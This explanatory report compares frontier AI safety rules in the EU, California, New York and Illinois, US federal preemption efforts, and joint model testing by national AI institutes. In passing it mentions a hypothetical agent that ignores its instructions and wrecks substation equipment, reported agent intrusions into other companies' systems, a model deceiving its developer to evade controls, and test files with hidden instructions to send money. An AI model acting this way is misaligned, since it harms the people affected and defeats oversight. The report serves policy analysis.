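On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one of the best-known promises in any framework, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful rivals may overtake it. That is also a good argument for a common threshold that would stop every developer, but none of the three instruments contains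 one.

California's law was already in force. If the pledge was part of the framework Anthropic maintains under that law, Anthropic had until 26 March to publish the new version with a justification. The attorney general could sue if Anthropic missed the deadline, or if it had broken the pledge while it still applied. The law sets no test for how good the justification must be.

Anthropic may not have had to do even that much. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So a company can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state does not enforce. It still cannot legally mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could not go on advertising a pledge it had dropped.

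New York could not have acted in February 2026, because its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. After that, a developer that materially changes its framework will have the same 30 days to publish the new version and explain it. The new office could require developers to send it their frameworks directly, but it has no power to restore a pledge that a developer has dropped.

The EU has more room to act. A signatory must give the AI Office its updated framework, unredacted, within five business days of approving it, along with a log of what changed and why. It also commits to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead. The Commission could therefore ask Anthropic how its new policy fits that commitment. In February it could not have forced the company to answer, but since August it can demand documents, test the model and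 require safeguards. It still could not order Anthropic to bring back the pledge, and would have to show that Anthropic's handling of a specific model falls short of the AI Act.

### The three instruments compared

The EU column describes the Code's safety and security chapter, except for the penalty, which is for breaching the AI Act. The Act applies whether or not a company has signed the Code.

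| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with models posing systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Required content | Framework with measurable risk tiers, safety margins and rules for proceeding; a report on each model | Published framework describing thresholds, safeguards and security; a report on each model | Nearly the same, described "in detail"; also a statement of ownership |
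| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators before release, or a justification for using none; access for evaluators after release | None required; the developer describes its use of third parties | None required; the developer describes its use of third parties |
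| Maximum penalty | 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A developer with worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The state laws probably work more through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit than through fines.

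The EU and US rules also differ in scope. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. The US threshold is ten times higher, so it should take longer to cover models well behind the frontier.

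### One incident under all three

Suppose that in 2027 a developer that has $2 billion in revenue and has signed the Code sells a frontier model in the EU, California and New York. An electricity company in Portugal uses the model to run an agent that maintains its software. The agent ignores its instructions, enters a substation's control system and wrecks equipment beyond repair. A hospital loses power and a patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer learns that its model was responsible and that copies of the agent are still active in two other substations that supply hospitals.

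The incident counts under both state laws because the developer lost control of a model and someone died. Neither law limits reports to harm within the state. The developer then has these deadlines:

- Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.: it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, because more people are in imminent danger. California and New York both set this 24-hour limit.
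- Wednesday 3 March: it owes the EU's AI Office, and the national authority where applicable, an initial report. The Code allows ten days for a death, but only two for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.: it must report to New York's new office, 72 hours after it had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred.
- Tuesday 16 March: California's 15 days for reporting to the state's Office of Emergency Services run out.

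The developer must also update the EU report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The strictest timetable is an alert within a day and a full report within two days. The EU report is also the longest. It must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response, while the two states require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A developer that has finished the EU report can reuse it for both states. The overlap adds some paperwork, but no set of rules prevents the developer from obeying the others.

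The two-day limit has a weaker legal basis than the others because it comes from the voluntary Code. The AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay". A company that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, could argue that three or four days was prompt enough, although the Commission might well use the Code as its benchmark.

A small change to the facts can remove the duty to report in California and New York, which matters more than any of these deadlines. If nobody is hurt and the damage comes to $200 million, the event no longer counts as a critical safety incident in either state, unless the model also deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Code would still require a report within two days. An intrusion like the one by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 could fall into this gap.

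### A first draft or an upper limit?

The California and New York laws contain good evidence that voluntary frameworks led to binding rules. In almost identical wording, both legislatures found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. Legislators could therefore copy from the voluntary frameworks, and the unevenness of those frameworks gave them a reason to make the practice compulsory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called his state's law a blueprint for others, and New York's governor agreed to follow it less than three months later.

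The opposite reading is that companies had shown legislators how little they would have to accept. The provisions legislators removed or weakened fit this reading quite well. According to the California State Assembly, California dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, both to address opposition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text omits the outside audits found in earlier drafts. New York also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, from original figures that IAPP gives as $10 million and $30 million. Most importantly, the version the New York legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the replacement does not.

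Company practice was not a strict upper limit, since California and New York both added requirements. California added incident reports, summaries of internal risks, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for developers that break their frameworks. New York added a much shorter reporting deadline and an office that can write further rules. These additions mostly concern what a developer must disclose and whether it follows its own framework. Neither state made developers test for more dangers or accept less risk than they had chosen.

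The EU went further. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, since five companies may each do part of what the Code now expects every signatory to do in full. For example, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

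The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that companies' frameworks seeded the law, and partly supports the claim that they set a ceiling on it in the two states. Even there, it is hard to show that the voluntary frameworks kept the laws weaker. California's legislature narrowed its bill to meet opposition, and companies could have opposed audits just as strongly without publishing a framework. Governor Newsom had also vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York's governor complained of vagueness. Her complaint was fair as applied to the ban on unreasonable risk, because nobody had agreed on how to measure that risk or how much of it was unreasonable. Without the companies' texts, the states might have passed tougher laws or none at all.

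Company practice still influences the Code now that it has been drafted. Because the Code defines best practice by what leading providers accept, a pledge that one company drops and the others never make will eventually stop counting as best practice. The main protection against this is the Code's requirement for the state of the art. The Code defines this as going beyond best practice, and it includes research done outside the companies. How well this protection works will depend on whether the AI Office has enough experts to tell a developer that its framework has fallen behind. In July 2025 the safety chapter's chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit and warned that nobody in the office had the job of following the research frontier.

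## What happens when US states and the federal government disagree?

When a US state and the federal government disagree about AI, the state's law stands until Congress or a court displaces it. By December 2026 neither had displaced a state law on frontier AI safety. California, New York and Illinois each had such a law, while the federal government had executive orders, proposals and a voluntary accord with six companies.

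### How the states got ahead of Congress

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months later.

Agreeing on a federal AI bill is harder because Congress also has to settle what happens to the states' laws. Members who agree that developers should report incidents can still split over whether Illinois may require more. Congress itself is also fragmented. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for a single House panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders opposed because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

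State legislators could act alone, and they could copy other states' laws. New York had already replaced most of its RAISE Act with California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 then took its computing power and revenue thresholds, and its definition of catastrophic risk, from the same text. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, maximum penalties, ownership statement and fee for large developers all resemble New York's. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on both states' laws.

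The borrowing let Illinois act very quickly. The bill had been idle since April 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", and was probably a placeholder. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsor filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the rewritten bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The legislature could hardly have drafted the law from scratch in 16 days, so Illinois is good evidence that earlier rule-writers make later binding rules easier.

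Illinois also went further than the laws it copied. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, an idea California and New York had dropped.

### What the Illinois audit would check

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor could still be lenient with a client, hoping to get next year's contract.

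The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. If a developer's framework promises a test for biological weapons risks before every release and the developer skips it once, the auditor should report a deviation. If the framework had never promised the test, the same release could get a clean report. The audit therefore makes it harder for a developer to break its promises unnoticed.

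The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could check quite different things.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, but the Act gives the state access only to a redacted audit report. A clean audit gives the developer no legal protection, but skipping the audit carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

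### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In June, Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the laws, announced that they had agreed to make their bills work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

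McNerney's bill, SB 813, shrank a great deal before it became law. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a version under which certified developers might have gained protection from lawsuits over their models. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of that version. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the version also had a category of "advanced safety standard" against which auditors could assess a model. The final law includes neither the commission nor the advanced standards.

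The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The legal benefit is slight, because a judge might well have admitted such an audit as evidence anyway.

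Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with California's AI rules must register first. Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. The final version bars auditors from seeking a job with the client during the audit, but an earlier draft also barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

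| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year | No | No |
| Who audits | A third party the developer hires | An organisation the state has designated | Any registered auditor |
| Criteria | The Act's framework rules and accepted auditing standards | Methods the auditor proposes, under criteria the agency will publish | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
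| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | The agency registers auditors and can remove them |
| Legal benefit of an audit | None | A court may weigh it as evidence | None |
| Key date | 1 January 2028 | Agency criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

Illinois requires audits but doesn't screen auditors, while California screens auditors but doesn't require audits. The two laws might end up complementing each other, because a developer will probably want one audit that covers both states, and from 2029 the auditor would have to register in California to do that work. Both laws refer to outside standards that barely exist, and it's less clear what either state will do if auditors have no good standard to apply.

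### Two ways to lose a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can displace a state law. This is called preemption, and it can happen in several ways, two of which matter most here.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Illinois did the equivalent to its cities in SB 315, which reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot pass its own version.

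Under conflict preemption, a federal law can override a state rule even if it doesn't mention state law. This happens if a company can't obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose a federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident. A developer could satisfy both laws by reporting within Illinois's 72-hour deadline. A court might still find obstruction if Congress had chosen ten days so that companies could investigate before reporting. Illinois has removed one likely source of conflict by letting developers redact their published documents where federal law requires it.

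To override a state law, the federal government needs something with the force of law, such as a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law by itself.

### The federal attempts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband programme money not spent on building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these measures and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which argues that the administration has no power to preempt state law.

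On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC has the stronger argument, at least for frontier safety. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads existing law, and there is no federal frontier safety statute for a state law to conflict with.

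The federal government has come closest to success in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's AI Act, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, but Colorado's governor had already asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024. That act also did not concern catastrophic risk.

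Only Congress can settle the matter with certainty. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years. The bill would also codify existing federal programmes (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

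The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California had used. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar would apply to obligations already enacted. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI.

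On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum. State laws that protect the public more than the federal law does would stay in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Illinois could then keep its audits even if Congress required none. Trahan has published only a summary of the proposal. Someone would still have to decide which of two different laws protects people more.

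| Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed, but displaces no state law by itself |
| Lawsuits against Colorado | No ruling before the state replaced its law |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced but not passed; sponsor rewriting the preemption clause |

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. Those majorities are comfortable but fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. A federal floor would therefore need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national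 standard". The state laws will probably remain in place for a while.

The states and the federal government could compromise by dividing responsibility. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties agreed in November that Washington should oversee national and international risks, while the states should govern AI in areas they already oversee. Catastrophic risk from frontier models looks like a national risk, so this position protects SB 315 less than it protects a state law on AI in insurance, for example.

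### The White House accord

The administration has also dealt with the companies directly. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking them to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

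The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* sets out four layers of control that each company promised to have:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from breaking into other systems
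- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method. A company could hire a lenient evaluator, give it a narrow task and still comply. The evaluator reports to the company's board, whereas an Illinois developer will have to publish a redacted report.

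The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Congress had not enacted them by early December. A separate order of the same date gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", a term with no settled technical meaning.

State law could make parts of the accord legally enforceable, which the White House did not do. Under SB 315, as under the California and New York laws, large developers are expected to draw on "industry-consensus best practices". If the companies' meetings produce such practices and a developer writes them into its framework, a state attorney general could sue the developer for not following them.

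### Accepting another government's rule

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one government's law by complying with another's. California's SB 53 has one for incident reports. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead. New York has a similar clause. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that only Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent audits.

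Suppose a federal agency adopted one of these rules, each of which also keeps the states' 24-hour alert for imminent danger and meets their other conditions:

- Reports within ten days and no audits: this could satisfy California, which allows 15 days, but not New York or Illinois, which allow 72 hours.
- Reports within 48 hours and no audits: this could satisfy California and New York.
- Reports within 48 hours and a strict annual audit: this could satisfy all three.

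The strictest state therefore sets the conditions a federal rule must meet to replace all the states' rules. This resembles Trahan's floor, except that the states decide what counts as equivalent and Congress does not have to pass anything.

The clauses can also make nonbinding guidance enforceable. Once Illinois has designated a federal guidance document and a developer has chosen to follow it, failing to meet it violates Illinois law. This is a good way to coordinate rules written by different governments, because each government keeps its own enforcement and the company follows one text.

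So far, though, the clauses have little federal regulation to recognise. The White House accord includes outside audits but no incident reporting, and a confidential review framework is unlikely to appear on a list on a public website. The clauses also recognise only federal rules. A report to California does not count in Illinois, and neither does the report required by the EU's Code of Practice, which is longer and often due sooner. Extending the clauses to other states and the EU would help companies more right now than waiting for federal rules.

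### Does the patchwork only add cost?

The most vocal critic of the patchwork of state laws is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members would save money and have more freedom under a light national rule. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and all other effects account for the remaining $39 billion. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, predates the New York and Illinois laws, and gives almost no indication of what those laws cost a developer.

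The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number introduced is alarming but mostly irrelevant, because only enacted laws require compliance.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a stronger argument at a panel on 1 December. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, and said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both points are fair, but neither applies to the three frontier laws, which are close to identical and whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even if an Illinois audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have one.

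Some of the overlap is pure duplication that doesn't make models safer. Illinois requires an annual ownership statement and a contribution to administrative costs, on top of those New York requires. Companies must report a serious incident to California, New York and two Illinois offices, with much the same content in each report. But even law firms, which have no reason to play down complicated rules because they earn money from them, expect companies to combine the work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests integrating the Illinois programme with those for California and New York.

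The cost to auditors could be a bigger problem. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors split that cost through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could afford that, but it might be too much for a small group of safety researchers, who may be best able to examine a frontier model.

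The state laws do add safety requirements on paper, contrary to the claim that they add no safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's compulsory audit the most significant difference from the other two states' laws, and notes that Illinois protects whistleblowers while New York does not. No one yet knows whether these additions reduce harm, because the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

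### Did the states push companies towards a national law?

State legislators say their experiments give Congress something to build on. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the December panel. He withdrew his own frontier AI bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Both would lose influence under broad preemption.

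The content of the federal measures supports them. The FRONTIER Act covers the same subjects as the state laws and uses California's computing threshold, and the White House accord includes outside auditors less than three months after Illinois required them. Illinois may not have been the cause, however, because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which gave everyone a separate reason to want outside checks.

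The evidence that state laws made companies want national safety rules is weaker. The technology industry was already backing the ten-year moratorium in the summer of 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier safety law. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The prospect of many state laws did make companies ask Congress to act, but they first asked it to block those laws.

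Warnings about fragmentation have not reliably stopped the states either. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, when the bill still had its ceiling. A floor should appeal to CCIA even less, because any state could still ask for more, and Schruers said at the panel that the real question was whether the country has a harmonised approach.

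## Can national AI institutes agree on how to measure danger?

Illinois will soon require auditors to follow best practices that barely exist, and the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to sort models into measurable tiers of risk. Both depend on being able to measure what a model can do. Suppose a law banned the release of any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The developer's testers try 20 times, and the model fails every time. A government's testers run the same test 200 times, and the model succeeds 6 times. Neither team has made a mistake, because a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time will fail 20 times in a row slightly more often than not. But whether the developer has broken the law depends on which team's result counts. A legal limit on a dangerous capability therefore needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it.

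### Who can make a company submit to testing?

The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office all evaluate advanced models. The AI Office is an EU body, not a national one, but it is the only one of the three with legal authority.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel testing | None | None | Yes, through the Commission, since August 2026 |
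| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 | Can demand access for an evaluation, including to source code |
| Resources | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work |
| Published output | Test results and Inspect, a free platform for running tests | Draft guidance on testing; evaluations of Chinese models | Guidelines on the AI Act and support for the Code of Practice |

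The budgets are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the strongest testing team and the strongest legal powers belong to different institutions. If Britain's institute finds a serious problem, it has no power to act on it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but it is still building the facilities to test models itself.

The American and British institutes can test downloadable models without permission. CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an agreement with the company. For closed models, the developer decides how early the institutes get access and whether they see the version without safeguards. Trump's order of June 2026 leaves this unchanged because it only asks companies for early access.

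Both institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre was to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing, evaluate foreign AI systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad. Both institutes kept cyber and biological risks in their missions, so the renaming probably changed their testing less than it changed what they might do with the results.

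### CAISI's work on standards

CAISI has the most direct connection to standard-setting because it is part of NIST. In early 2026 it published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until 31 March. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. NIST describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

The draft asks evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result. This matters because a high score on chemistry exam questions, for example, does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft says that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when a human takes part. This is a serious limitation because many of the dangers legislators worry about involve a person working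 with a model over days or weeks.

CAISI has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, for systems that act on a user's behalf. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists its three parts: supporting American participation in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) adds that the programme covers interoperability, meaning whether agents from different companies can work together. This work is useful, and industry has its own reasons to want it done, but it is about making agents easier to adopt safely and sets no limit on what an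 agent may be capable of.

### Three joint tests

The best evidence on whether institutes can agree comes from an international network that has published three joint testing exercises. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU set up the network in November 2024.

**School maths and reading, late 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose easy public benchmarks on purpose, because they wanted to study the testing and not the model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* shows:

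| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes of the gap. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After Singapore's correction, the gap shrank to 1.6 points. This was a good result for cooperation, but the British and American margins of error still did not overlap. If the legal limit had been 95 percent, only the American result would have exceeded it at first. After the correction, the Singaporean result would have too, but the British one still would not have.

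The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, had a different cause. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving its instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. The American team measured a score 9.4 points higher than the British team did, though nobody had made an error. How much effort to put into the instructions depends on the purpose of the test. For setting a limit on danger, the higher score is probably the right one to use, since a person determined to misuse a model will also work on the instructions.

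Only the American institute ran the multilingual benchmark, which covered 14 languages, so those results could not be compared across testers. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) announced the next exercise, a test of safeguards led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, in February 2025. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers nine languages besides English in depth, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The exercise tested how two open models responded to harmful requests in five categories, including violent crime and privacy. Singapore ran all the multilingual tests on its own platform, and the other institutes judged the answers in their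 own languages.

This design removed the software differences that had caused trouble in 2024, but it also kept the institutes from checking whether they would have produced the same answers. They could still compare human and automated judgement. In Kiswahili, for instance, the models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A judge who gives weight to the disclaimer could pass such an answer.

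The last exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and had two strands. Singapore again ran the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 percent.

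Those figures rest on human judgement, and the two models used as automated judges often gave different verdicts. One differed from the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, and both were usually more lenient. They classed one request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as benign. The human annotators also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Debugging cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what counts as harm.

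Britain led the cybersecurity strand, in which its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking exercises. They first agreed on common settings, then each varied something different. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the models' limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) gave almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most, but results also varied by chance. On the easier set of 79 exercises, one model solved 45 in some of its ten attempts at each but not in others, so two testers who ran each exercise once under the same conditions could get quite different scores.

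In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, hurt the performance of Model E but not Model F. UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports the opposite. The full report is more credible because of its detailed analysis, but a regulator who read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

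### What the network agreed in 2026

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's mandate changed too. The network has since published principles and guidance, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after the one on agents.

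UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the network listed in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should, among other things, state their aims, make results repeatable, report uncertainty and take account of different languages. These points are hard to dispute, so the open questions are more revealing. Members had not settled whether a test should rest on an account of how a capability would lead to real harm, what evaluators should keep secret, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

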